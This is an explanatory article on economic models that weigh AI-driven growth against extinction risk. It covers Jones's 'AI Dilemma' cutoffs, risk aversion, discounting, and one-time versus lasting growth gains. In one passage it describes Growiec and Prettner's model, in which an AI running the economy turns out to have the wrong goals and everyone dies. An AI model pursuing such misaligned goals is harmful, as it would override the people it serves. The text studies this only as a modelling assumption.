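# How Large a Growth Boost from AI, and When? The Growth Assumption in Models that Weigh AI's Benefits against Extinction Risk

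## What does a growth-versus-risk model assume about AI's growth boost?

Growth-versus-risk models weigh the material gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) against the chance that it kills everyone. They come from growth economics, the study of why living standards rise over decades. In these models, a social planner, a single benevolent decision-maker acting for all of humanity, chooses whether to develop AI, which would bring faster growth and some probability of extinction. The economist solves for the cutoff, also called the acceptable risk, which is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which the planner still prefers to develop AI. The cutoff depends on how much AI speeds up growth, which economists must assume because AI has not yet transformed any economy.

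In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones supposed that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, from the 2 percent that Americans are used to, and asked what risk would be worth running for it. A later version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In a talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones called the question of how small a risk is small enough the Oppenheimer question. In the film's telling, the physicists worried before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that the chance was really small.

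### Consumption and the value of a year of life

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. It grows when the economy adds workers or capital (machines, buildings, computers), or when the same workers and capital produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Estimates of AI's economic effect are usually given as GDP or TFP figures. Jones's models include neither and instead assume that consumption per person rises at a fixed yearly rate. Consumption is the part of output that people use themselves rather than invest. "10 percent growth" in these models therefore means that people consume 10 percent more each year, which is a stronger claim than 10 percent more output.

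An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists' measure of wellbeing, utility, reflects this through a parameter called risk aversion, written gamma (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69, without limit. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and the total gain from all further doublings never exceeds 1. The parameter is called risk aversion because people for whom extra money quickly loses value have little reason to gamble what they already have to get more.

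The planner also needs to put a dollar value on life. US agencies commonly value a statistical life at around $10 million, so society would pay $100,000 per person to remove a 1 percent risk of death. Jones divided the $10 million by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left and got $250,000 for a year of life. Consumption per person was about $40,000 a year, so a year of life was worth roughly six years of consumption.

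The inputs have changed since then. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) kept the value of a statistical life at $10 million but put consumption per person at $56,000 for 2023, which would lower the ratio to about 4.5. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023, which gives a ratio of 5.9. Six is still a reasonable estimate if both inputs come from the same year.

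### How long to run AI, or whether to run it at all

Jones built two models with different growth assumptions. In the first, the planner decides how many years to leave AI switched on. Each year of use adds 10 percent to consumption and carries a fixed hazard rate, the probability that a catastrophe happens that year if it has not happened already. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, humanity has about a 67 percent chance of surviving 40 years. To simplify the algebra, Jones assumed that all the growth and risk arrive at the moment the planner decides.

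The planner's best policy is to run AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard rate, that value must rise from 6 to 10. Under log utility (γ = 1), it rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years of AI and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 it rises much faster, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher, after running a 4 percent risk of extinction.

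If the hazard is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, and the planner never uses AI. Jones made this point about the hazard rate, but it applies equally to growth. With a 1 percent hazard, the planner would also never use an AI that delivered 5 percent growth instead of 10, at any γ Jones considered.

Oddly, consumption in this model stops growing once AI is switched off. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden 2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper for non-economists, adds 2 percent growth in the years without AI. The planner then runs AI for less time, 15 years instead of 37 in one calibration. The model's other weakness is its hazard rate, since Jones wrote that his values of 1 and 2 percent were "completely made up".

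His second model avoids both difficulties. The planner decides once whether to adopt AI permanently or never adopt it, and without AI, growth continues at 2 percent. The extinction risk comes once, at the moment of adoption. Jones did not have to guess its size, because he used the growth figure to calculate the largest risk worth taking. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) instead keeps the hazard rate and, in some scenarios, lets it rise as consumption grows, since a bigger and faster-growing economy may itself create new dangers.

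### The benchmark model

Every worked figure from here on uses Jones's second model, with his 2023 numbers, as its benchmark. Consumption per person is 1 today and, without AI, grows 2 percent a year forever. The planner adds up the utility of all future years but discounts later years, giving them less weight. Jones's effective discount rate of 2 percent a year is the sum of 1 percent for preferring sooner to later, net of the birth rate, and 1 percent for ordinary mortality, since people who die in the meantime will not enjoy the later consumption. At this rate, wellbeing 35 years from now counts about half as much as wellbeing today. The weights on all future years add up to 1/0.02, or 50, so an endless future at today's living standard counts as much as 50 undiscounted years of it.

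Utility is 6 + log *c* for γ = 1 and 7 − 1/*c* for γ = 2, where *c* is consumption. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, so the constants are needed to make the utility of being alive positive. At *c* = 1, the average American's current consumption, both forms give a utility of 6. One more unit of consumption is then worth one unit of utility, so a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as intended. The second form can never exceed 7, so at γ = 2 the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum wellbeing that consumption could provide.

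Welfare is the discounted sum of utility. If consumption grows at a constant rate *g*, the sum has a short answer in each case:

$$W_{\gamma=1} = \frac{6}{0.02} + \frac{g}{0.02^2} \qquad\qquad W_{\gamma=2} = \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+g}$$

The first term in each formula is the value of a constant flow, which is fifty times the constant. In the log case, the second term is the value that growth adds. In the γ = 2 case, the second term is the value lost because people are not infinitely rich, and it shrinks as growth speeds up. Setting growth to 2 percent gives the value of a world without AI.

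| | Utility | Utility today | Upper limit | Welfare without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6 + log *c* | 6 | none | 300 + 50 = 350 |
| γ = 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6 | 7 | 350 − 25 = 325 |

Now let AI kill everyone with probability δ at the start, and otherwise deliver its faster growth. Extinction is worth zero, so the gamble is worth (1 − δ) times welfare with AI. The planner takes it as long as that product exceeds welfare without AI, and the cutoff is the δ at which the two are equal:

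$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{W_{\text{without}}}{W_{\text{with}}}$$

At Jones's 10 percent growth rate, welfare with AI is 550 for γ = 1 and 341.7 for γ = 2, and the extinction-risk cutoffs are 36 percent and 4.9 percent. Jones's table lists 35 percent and 4.9 percent. The first figure differs slightly because he used γ = 1.01 instead of exactly 1.

Population drops out of the formula because it multiplies both sides. The planner therefore counts the certain death of a tenth of humanity the same as a 10 percent chance that all of humanity dies, a view many people would reject. Jones pointed out that a planner who thought extinction worse would accept less risk. Growiec and Prettner added that families and societies can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from extinction. Both points suggest that the benchmark cutoffs are on the high side.

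The benchmark's third simplification, leaving out medical gains, has the opposite effect, understating what a successful AI might be worth. But it is the only way to isolate the effect of the growth assumption. When Jones assumed that AI would also halve ordinary mortality, from 1 percent a year to half a percent, the cutoff for γ = 2 rose from 4.9 to 29 percent. He argued that longer life and extinction are in the same units, whereas consumption has diminishing returns.

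Jones gave lower cutoffs in his later talks. At the San Francisco Fed, he gave 2 percent for γ = 2 and 0.5 percent for γ = 3, compared with 4.9 and 1.9 percent in the 2023 paper. Houlden describes a revised model in which the planner can discount future generations at a different rate from the one individuals apply to their own futures. The 2023 version is easier to check by hand, and comparing growth assumptions only requires using the same model throughout.

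### Five choices inside one number

"AI raises growth to 10 percent" combines five assumptions, four of which Jones made in the benchmark model without much discussion.

The obvious assumption is the size of the boost, meaning how far growth rises above its old rate. Economists distinguish between a level effect, a one-time rise in income after which growth returns to normal, and a growth-rate effect, a lasting rise in the yearly rate. Jones assumed a growth-rate effect.

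The model also assumes that faster growth begins on the day the planner approves the technology, with no wait for laboratories to finish it or for firms to adopt it. A boost that starts immediately could still take decades to reach full strength, but in the benchmark growth jumps from 2 percent to 10 percent overnight. Jones himself doubts that anything like this would happen. He told the San Francisco Fed audience that technologies such as electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy because factories and organisations had to change around them. In a simulation by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, explosive growth is about 75 years away, according to Princeton's summary of a lecture on the work.

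The fourth choice is how long the boost lasts, and the model makes the extreme assumption that 10 percent growth continues forever. After a century, the average person would consume about 22,000 times as much as today, compared with 7.4 times at 2 percent growth. Discounting reduces the effect of this assumption, since the planner gives a year that far away only about 14 percent of the weight of the current year.

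The last assumption is the share of the gain that reaches consumption, which is all of it in the benchmark. An economy that grows by adding chips, power plants and robots has to build them, and the output used to build them can't be consumed that year. In Growiec and Prettner's equations, for example, capital grows by output minus consumption minus wear and tear.

The benchmark also assumes that the danger arrives at the same time as the reward. However, Jones (2026) argued in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the hard-to-automate tasks that delay the large gains may cause some of the dangers to arrive earlier.

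Published estimates of the size of AI's boost to annual growth differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.53 to 0.71 percent to TFP and 0.93 to 1.56 percent to GDP over ten years, as cited in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026). The GDP gain is about 0.1 to 0.15 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner expect growth to head towards 20 to 30 percent a year once machines can do every job, because output could then expand as fast as computing power has historically grown. A Conversable Economist blog post on Jones's latest article, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), falls between these estimates. Houlden cites the researcher Tom Davidson, who in 2021 tentatively gave a 30 percent probability to growth above 30 percent a year, lasting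 at least ten years, before 2100. Part of the gap between these figures reflects real disagreement about AI, and part comes from comparing a ten-year forecast with a description of a later, fully automated economy.

### Why Jones chose 10 percent

Jones did not offer 10 percent as a forecast. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and none of the inventions he listed in his San Francisco talk (electricity, antibiotics, transistors, the internet and the smartphone) raised that rate. One explanation he gave is that ideas get harder to find, so each great invention only keeps growth from slowing.

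In Jones's kind of growth model, long-run living standards grow in proportion to the number of people looking for new ideas. Raising growth from 2 to 10 percent would require the research workforce to grow at least five times as fast. Human populations cannot grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers conceivably could, because a program that does research can run in a million copies. Jones wrote that some observers think 10 percent growth is possible, and that by picking so high a figure he was "giving the benefit of the doubt" to an AI that turns out to be incredibly useful. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes 10 percent as one of the most optimistic forecasts and reports his warning that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. In San Francisco he called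 the figure "pretty speculative".

There is also an argument for assuming a large growth boost in a model that includes extinction risk. An AI that only helps people draft emails a little faster is unlikely to cause human extinction. Jones thinks AI is most likely to threaten survival in the same worlds where it transforms living standards. If that is right, a modest growth figure fits poorly in a model about extinction, because it describes a different and much safer technology.

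How much the generous growth assumption matters depends on γ. At γ = 2, it strengthens Jones's case for caution. A planner promised 10 percent growth forever will accept at most a 4.9 percent risk of extinction, and even infinite consumption from the first day would raise that cutoff only to 7.1 percent. A planner promised less growth would accept less risk, so the case for caution holds even for a reader who thinks 10 percent is far too high.

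Under log utility, each extra percentage point of permanent growth adds 25 units to welfare in the benchmark, whether it is the third point or the tenth. Welfare has no ceiling, so overstating AI's growth boost also overstates the benefit of taking the risk. The 36 percent risk that the log planner accepts therefore depends heavily on the assumption of 10 percent growth.

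## How much extinction risk does each assumed growth rate justify?

Jones's first model is the quickest way to turn a growth rate into a tolerable risk. One more year of AI raises consumption in every later year by the growth rate, but it also carries a chance, the hazard rate, of losing all of those years, each worth six years of consumption. The extra year is therefore worth having only if the growth rate is more than six times the hazard rate.

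The highest hazard rate at which the planner would switch AI on is then growth divided by six. That maximum is 1.7 percent a year at 10 percent growth and 5 percent a year at 30 percent growth. Acemoglu's estimates, near the bottom of the published range, include a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.066 percent a year. Even if all of that gain reached consumption, the tolerable hazard would be 0.011 percent a year, about one chance in 9,000.

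Risk aversion does not affect this threshold, only how long the planner then keeps AI running. Jones's calculation assumes 10 percent growth and two hazard rates, 1 and 2 percent. The table adds two rates in between, calculated from his formula.

| Yearly hazard | Growth divided by hazard | Years of AI use, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.25% | 8 | 20 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
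| 1.5% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under log utility, the recommended period of AI use shrinks steadily as the hazard rises, from 40 years at 1 percent to zero at 1.7 percent and above. Each unit by which the ratio in the second column exceeds six adds ten years. Jones remarked that the plausible range for the hazard surely includes both 1 and 2 percent, so this model cannot settle whether to use AI for four decades or not at all.

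An error in the assumed growth rate does similar damage. With the hazard held at 1 percent, a planner with log utility never uses AI if it brings growth of 6 percent or less. Raising growth from 10 to 30 percent extends that planner's use of AI from 40 years to 80 and raises the total risk of extinction from 33 to 55 percent. A planner with γ = 2 is far less sensitive once growth is fast. The same increase extends AI use from 4.5 years to 5 and raises the total risk from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

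### When the economy also grows without AI

The six-to-one rule favors AI too much because it ignores ordinary growth. Houlden's extension includes that growth, at 2 percent a year. A year of AI then adds only 8 percent to consumption, since 2 percent would have come anyway. The future that the planner puts at risk is also worth more, because people would have grown richer even without AI.

In the benchmark with log utility, this correction lowers the highest tolerable hazard from 1.7 percent to 1.1 percent. A permanent 1 percent rise in consumption is worth half a unit of welfare, so a year of AI at 10 percent growth adds about 4 units. A 1 percent hazard reduces expected welfare by 1 percent of the 350 units that the world is worth without AI, or 3.5 units, so the planner still starts, but only just. At γ = 2, a permanent 1 percent rise is worth only a quarter of a unit, because much of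 it goes to people who will already be better off than people today. The year of AI then adds 2 units, the 1 percent hazard takes away 3.25, and the highest tolerable hazard is 0.6 percent.

This is why, in Houlden's results, the window for a nearly log planner fell from 37 years to 15 and planners with higher risk aversion stopped using AI. (The initial window is 37 years, not 40, because Houlden set γ at 1.01.) The correction matters much less when AI growth is very fast, because two points of ordinary growth are a much smaller share of 30 percent growth than of 5 percent. At 30 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the correction shortens the log planner's window in the benchmark from 80 years to 70.

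Houlden also let the planner delay AI while researchers made it safer. With 30 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, a six-month pause lowered the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent but delayed growth by half a year. The pause was worthwhile only when risk aversion was low and either the planner was patient or the pause cut the hazard to 0.9 percent. In the best case it raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent. In most of the other cases it lowered that value.

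In a further exercise, the planner chose how long to pause, and the hazard fell by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. Houlden concluded that a pause is justified only if the hazard falls quickly and either risk aversion or the discount rate is low. This conclusion is now in doubt, because Houlden added a notice in August 2025 that the code had found a local optimum (the best choice among nearby ones) rather than the best choice overall. Corrected code gives pauses longer than zero for some of the settings, but the post still shows the original table. The error does not affect the 15-year window or the six-month pause.

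### Cutoffs for a one-time risk

The benchmark model gives one extinction-risk cutoff for each growth rate. At 3 percent growth and γ = 2, the value lost because people are not infinitely rich is 1/(0.02 + 0.03), or 20 units. Welfare is therefore 350 − 20 = 330 with AI, compared with 325 without it. The cutoff is (330 − 325)/330, or about 1.5 percent.

The first row of the table is a one-time gain, in which consumption jumps by 0.66 percent on the first day and then grows at 2 percent as before.

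| Growth with AI | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Share of the largest possible gain, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, after a one-time 0.66% rise | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 6.7% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 43% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 67% |
| 20% | 56% | 5.9% | 82% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% | 88% |
| Infinite consumption | 100% | 7.1% | 100% |

At γ = 2, going from the smallest gain to 10 percent growth multiplies the acceptable risk by almost a hundred, while going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption less than doubles it.

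The reason is the upper limit on wellbeing. Welfare is 325 without AI and can never exceed 350, so AI can add at most 25 units through consumption. A one-time gain of 0.66 percent adds less than a hundredth of that. Growth of 10 percent adds two-thirds, and faster growth can add no more than the remaining third. Raising growth from 2 to 3 percent adds 5 units, while raising it from 10 to 20 percent adds less than 4.

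Twenty years from now, the average person would have a utility of 6.33 without AI, 6.86 with 10 percent growth and 6.998 with 30 percent growth, on a scale with a maximum of 7. With 30 percent growth, that person would consume about 55 times as much as with 10 percent growth but would be hardly better off.

With γ = 2, the extinction-risk cutoff is 4.9 percent if AI brings 10 percent growth and 6.3 percent if it brings 30 percent growth. But the cutoff for 3 percent growth is thirty times the cutoff for a one-time, permanent income gain of two-thirds of a percent. Precision would therefore matter most for the modest forecasts, which get less attention in arguments about extinction.

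Jones derived a formula for the most extreme case, in which AI delivers infinite consumption at once. At γ = 2 it reduces to

$$\delta^*_{\infty} = \frac{1}{1+6} \times \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{g_0}{0.02}}$$

where 6 is the value of a year of life and *g*₀ is growth without AI. The first fraction is the share of maximum wellbeing that people lack today, one-seventh. The second is the part of that shortfall that would remain, on average over the discounted future, if AI never came. With 2 percent growth it is one-half. Half of one-seventh is 7.1 percent.

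For γ = 3, Jones found an extinction-risk cutoff of 1.9 percent at 10 percent growth and 2.6 percent with infinite consumption. He told SIEPR that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity", in which growth becomes infinite, because "we're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates." For γ of 2 or 3, that is roughly right but slightly overstated. The blogger harsimony made the same observation about Jones's results in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024).

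It is badly wrong under log utility, where the cutoff rises from 36 to 100 percent. Jones's own figure for infinite consumption is 93.4 percent, because his γ of 1.01 puts a ceiling on wellbeing. Utility starts at 6 and could rise to 106, but consumption would have to grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ to get it halfway there. With exact log utility and infinite consumption, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones called that result unappealing and noted that it fits with the large economic literature that assumes γ above 1. harsimony adds that in finance, strategies based on log utility lead to very risky portfolios.

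The log column is strange at lower growth rates too. A planner with log utility accepts an even chance of extinction once growth with AI reaches 16 percent, well below the 20 to 30 percent that some economists expect from full automation. Anyone who combines log utility with one of those forecasts is therefore committed to accepting gambles that almost nobody would openly defend.

### Growth without AI, and the income of the person asked

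The benchmark also assumes 2 percent growth without AI. If growth would otherwise slow to 1 percent, AI would add more, and the risk cutoff for 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 7.3 percent at γ = 2 and from 36 to 41 percent under log utility. Growiec and Prettner, who use 1.75 percent, cite ageing populations, research that yields less for the same effort, and the cost of cutting carbon emissions as reasons to expect slower growth. They also note that AI short of full automation could offset some of the slowdown. Growth from such AI belongs in the baseline without dangerous AI, which lowers the extinction risk worth accepting for dangerous AI.

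The benchmark also describes an average American. Jones pointed out that people on low incomes should be more willing to gamble. At γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, someone who consumes half the American average has a cutoff of 10 percent, twice the benchmark figure. Someone who consumes four times the average has a cutoff of 1.2 percent. The same growth forecast justifies about eight times as much risk for the first person as for the second. Jones also told SIEPR he worried that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

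### How much growth would published risk estimates require?

The table can also be read backwards, to find the growth rate at which a given extinction risk would be just acceptable under the benchmark. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates of that risk. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.38 percent. On the prediction platform Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 points. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about 10 percent over the same period. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run companies that build AI, have mentioned figures between 10 and 25 percent.

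| Extinction risk | Growth needed, γ = 1 | Growth needed, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 2.05% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.6% | no growth rate is enough |
| 25% | 6.7% | no growth rate is enough |

If the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are right, an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth every year would justify the risk even at γ = 2, provided that the extra growth lasted forever. If the company leaders' estimates are right and γ = 2, even infinite consumption would not justify the risk, so the growth forecast makes no difference. The forecast can change the decision when the risk is between these estimates, at a few percent. At γ = 2, the planner would then reject the risk if growth were 3 percent and accept it if growth were 5 percent.

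These comparisons are rough because most of the risk estimates cover the next 75 years as a whole, including the possibility that nobody builds an AI capable of causing extinction, while a cutoff applies when someone builds one. The risk given that such an AI exists must be higher than the overall estimate, so the growth rates in the table are on the low side.

### Why Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are so much lower

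Growiec and Prettner made the same kind of calculation in a paper they revised in April 2026. In their model, AI takes over the running of the economy. With some probability it turns out to have the wrong goals and everyone dies at once; otherwise, growth rises to between 5 and 40 percent. The extinction risk, which they call the probability of immediate misalignment, corresponds to the one-time extinction risk in the benchmark. Their risk aversion parameter, θ, is the same as γ.

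They regard γ = 1.5 as the realistic value, supported by empirical studies of how people respond to risk. With this value, utility in the benchmark is 8 − 2/√*c*, which again equals 6 today and makes a year of life worth six years of consumption. The table compares the two models, using Growiec and Prettner's results for their preferred discount rate of 3 percent.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1: Growiec and Prettner | γ = 1: benchmark | γ = 1.5: Growiec and Prettner | γ = 1.5: benchmark | γ = 2: Growiec and Prettner | γ = 2: benchmark |
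|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 17.6% | 0.11% | 6.3% | 0.0005% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 36% | 0.18% | 10.3% | 0.0009% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 34.9% | 56% | 0.25% | 13.0% | 0.0011% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 67% | 0.28% | 14.1% | 0.0012% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 73% | 0.30% | 14.7% | 0.0012% | 6.5% |

The paper has two slips. One passage gives the cutoff for 30 percent growth at γ = 1.5 as "about 0.0028%". The correct figure is 0.28 percent, which matches the paper's table (0.0028 as a probability), its closing discussion, and a recalculation from its formulas. In the column for a 1 percent discount rate, the γ = 1.5 entry for 5 percent growth repeats the entry for 10 percent. It should be about 0.11 percent.

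Under log utility, the benchmark's cutoff is only about twice as high at 10 percent growth, and a lower discount rate and a lower value of life explain nearly all of the difference. For the same growth, the benchmark's cutoffs are about 50 times higher at γ = 1.5 and more than 5,000 times higher at γ = 2, because the models put the zero point of utility in different places.

Growiec and Prettner leave out the constant that matches Jones's utility function to the American value of life. They measure consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the level below which a person dies, and set utility to zero at that level. The value of life then follows from how far above subsistence people live today, instead of being an input.

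The cutoffs in their table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. That figure looks very much like yearly consumption per person in dollars, which would make subsistence one dollar a year, too little for anyone to live on. At γ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is the multiple of subsistence, so people already enjoy 99.998 percent of all the wellbeing that consumption can ever give them, compared with 86 percent in the benchmark. At γ = 1.5 they enjoy 99.5 percent, compared with 75 percent in the benchmark. With so little left to gain, no growth rate can justify more than a tiny risk.

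This implies a value of life far above what people's choices reveal. At γ = 1.5, a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's model is worth about 430 years of consumption. If a year's consumption is $40,000, as in Jones, that is $17 million, more than the $10 million at which US agencies value an entire statistical life. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion.

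A more believable subsistence level, such as $1,000 a year, or 1/47 of what people consume, would bring the results much closer together. With 30 percent growth and everything else in Growiec and Prettner's calculation unchanged, the cutoff would rise from 0.28 to 9 percent at γ = 1.5 and from 0.0012 to 1.2 percent at γ = 2. Their conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion would accept almost no risk depends far more on the subsistence level than on anything about AI.

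The benchmark, γ = 2, has the opposite problem. Its utility of 7 − 1/*c* falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and is negative below that. Taken literally, the model implies that life on less than this is worse than death, though many people in poor countries live on less and plainly value their lives. At γ = 2, a utility function this simple cannot match the value of an American life without putting the zero point much too high for the rest of the world.

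Growiec and Prettner advise caution with their own results because of a related doubt about their method. One parameter has to describe both how willing people are to let consumption vary over time and how willing humanity is to risk extinction, and there is no evidence that the two are linked. The same caution applies to Jones's results, which rest on the same kind of utility function.

The cutoff still responds to growth in much the same way in both models. Raising growth with AI from 5 to 40 percent multiplies Growiec and Prettner's cutoff by 2.8 at γ = 1.5, and the benchmark's by 2.4. At γ = 2 the factors are 2.2 and 2. In both models most of the rise comes before growth reaches 20 percent.

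When γ is below 1, the assumed growth rate alone can determine whether the risk is justified. Growiec and Prettner include a case with γ = 0.7, in which the value of extra consumption falls more slowly than under log utility. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts a 40 percent risk for 5 percent growth. For 10 percent growth, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, because utility then grows as fast as the discount rate shrinks it, and the discounted sum is infinite. This result comes more from the choice of utility function than from anything about AI, and the empirical studies that Growiec and Prettner cite mostly point to values of γ above 1.

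### Patience

The discount rate also affects how much extinction risk a given growth rate justifies, and the direction of the effect depends on γ. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, since it cares more about the wealth that would follow. Their results under log utility are consistent with this. For 30 percent growth, the cutoff rises from 34 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent to 88 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent. At γ = 1.5, the same drop in the discount rate lowers the cutoff from 0.28 percent to 0.08 percent.

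Jones found the same reversal. When he cut the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the cutoff for infinite consumption fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3. As the rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff. A patient planner gives most weight to the distant future, and by then ordinary growth of 2 percent will have brought people close to the upper limit of wellbeing. Faster growth only gets them there sooner, while extinction would eliminate all of that future wellbeing.

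Log utility has no upper limit, so the gap in utility between the fast and the slow economy widens forever. For an extremely patient planner with log utility, the cutoff for extinction risk approaches one minus the ratio of growth without AI to growth with AI. If growth without AI is 2 percent, the cutoff is about 33 percent when AI raises growth to 3 percent, 80 percent when it raises growth to 10 percent, and 93 percent when it raises growth to 30 percent.

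## Is the gain a one-time rise in income or a lasting rise in the growth rate?

All the growth rates considered so far last forever. Published forecasts of AI's effect often give a total gain over about ten years instead, and the planner also needs to know what happens after that.

Suppose someone consumes $40,000 a year, the average in Jones's 2023 calibration. Without AI, their consumption would grow 2 percent a year. In one future, AI lifts consumption 7 percent above that path over ten years, and growth then returns to 2 percent. In the other, AI raises growth to 7 percent every year.

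| Years from now | Without AI | 7 percent higher after ten years | 7 percent growth every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $48,800 | $52,200 | $78,700 |
| 30 | $72,500 | $77,500 | $304,500 |
| 50 | $107,700 | $115,200 | $1,178,300 |

The first future is a level effect, and after fifty years this person is still 7 percent better off than without AI. The second is a growth-rate effect, and after fifty years consumption is eleven times what it would be without AI. Under log utility, the benchmark planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 0.9 percent for the level gain and up to 26 percent for the faster growth. At γ = 2, the cutoffs are 0.4 and 4.1 percent.

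A one-time rise in income is easy to confuse with a lasting rise in the growth rate, because a forecaster can state a ten-year gain as a yearly rate. The Chicago economist Chad Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, calculated that productivity growth of 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher after a decade. So "0.7 points a year" and "7 percent in ten years" describe the same decade, and a modeler has to assume what happens after it. If the extra growth stops, income stays 7 percent above the old path, but if it continues, the gap reaches 15 percent after twenty years and 41 percent after fifty.

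### What happens in year eleven

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years, based on the tasks AI can do and the savings on each. If this is a one-time rise in income that reaches consumption in full on the first day, it adds about 0.0066 to utility in every future year under log utility. The weights on those years add up to 50, so welfare rises from 350 to 350.33, and the cutoff for extinction risk is 0.33/350.33, or 0.09 percent.

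Spread over the decade, the same forecast amounts to 0.066 percent of extra growth a year. If that extra growth continues forever, the gain is 0.00066/0.02², or 1.65 units, and the cutoff is 0.47 percent, five times the cutoff for a one-time gain. At γ = 2, the cutoff rises only from 0.05 to 0.12 percent.

Almost all of this difference comes from the years after the forecast ends. If the 0.66 percent gain builds up over ten years and then stops growing, the cutoff under log utility is 0.085 percent, only slightly less than if the whole gain came at once.

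In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plotted AI scenarios as yearly paths of world GDP per person up to 2050, so they had to decide what happens to growth after several ten-year forecasts end. They started from a trend of 2.07 percent a year, fitted to data for 1950 to 2024. Goldman Sachs had estimated that widespread adoption of AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. O'Neill and colleagues converted this into an extra 0.68 percentage points of growth a year from 2026 to 2035, after which growth returns to 2.07 percent. For Acemoglu's forecast, they took the middle of his range for GDP, 1.25 percent over ten years, and converted it into an extra 0.12 points a year "from 2026 onwards", with no end date.

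The larger forecast, Goldman's, was therefore treated as a one-time rise in income, and the smaller one, Acemoglu's, as a lasting rise in the growth rate. The inconsistency is hard to see on a chart that ends in 2050, when Acemoglu's path is 3 percent above trend and Goldman's is 7 percent above. But if both paths continued, Acemoglu's would overtake Goldman's in the early 2080s. In the benchmark with log utility, the highest acceptable extinction risk is almost the same for both paths, 0.85 percent for Acemoglu's and 0.87 percent for Goldman's, although Goldman's ten-year gain is more than five times as large. If Acemoglu's extra growth also stopped in 2035, the highest acceptable risk for that path would be 0.16 percent.

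Goldman's second headline figure, also listed in *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), is an extra 1.5 percentage points a year of US labour productivity growth. Goldman tied this boost to a ten-year period after widespread adoption, so it would leave productivity about 16 percent higher but would not permanently raise the growth rate. Under log utility, the same boost to consumption growth justifies an extinction risk of 1.9 percent if it ends after ten years and 9.7 percent if it never ends.

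Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) does cover the later years. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Once firms have finished adopting AI, growth returns to trend except for a lasting gain of 0.04 percentage points, because the economy has shifted towards sectors where TFP grows faster. Under log utility, this small gain in growth is worth a full unit of welfare if it starts today, three times the 0.33 units from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. Even if it started thirty years from now, it would be worth 0.55 units, still more than Acemoglu's.

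*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a climate-economy model in which a given amount of AI adds less to growth as the economy becomes more productive, but the boost has no set end date. The model multiplies AI's contribution to yearly TFP growth by *A*^(−β), where *A* is the current level of productivity. With β = 1, the same amount of AI would add half as much growth once productivity had doubled.

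### How large can a one-time gain be?

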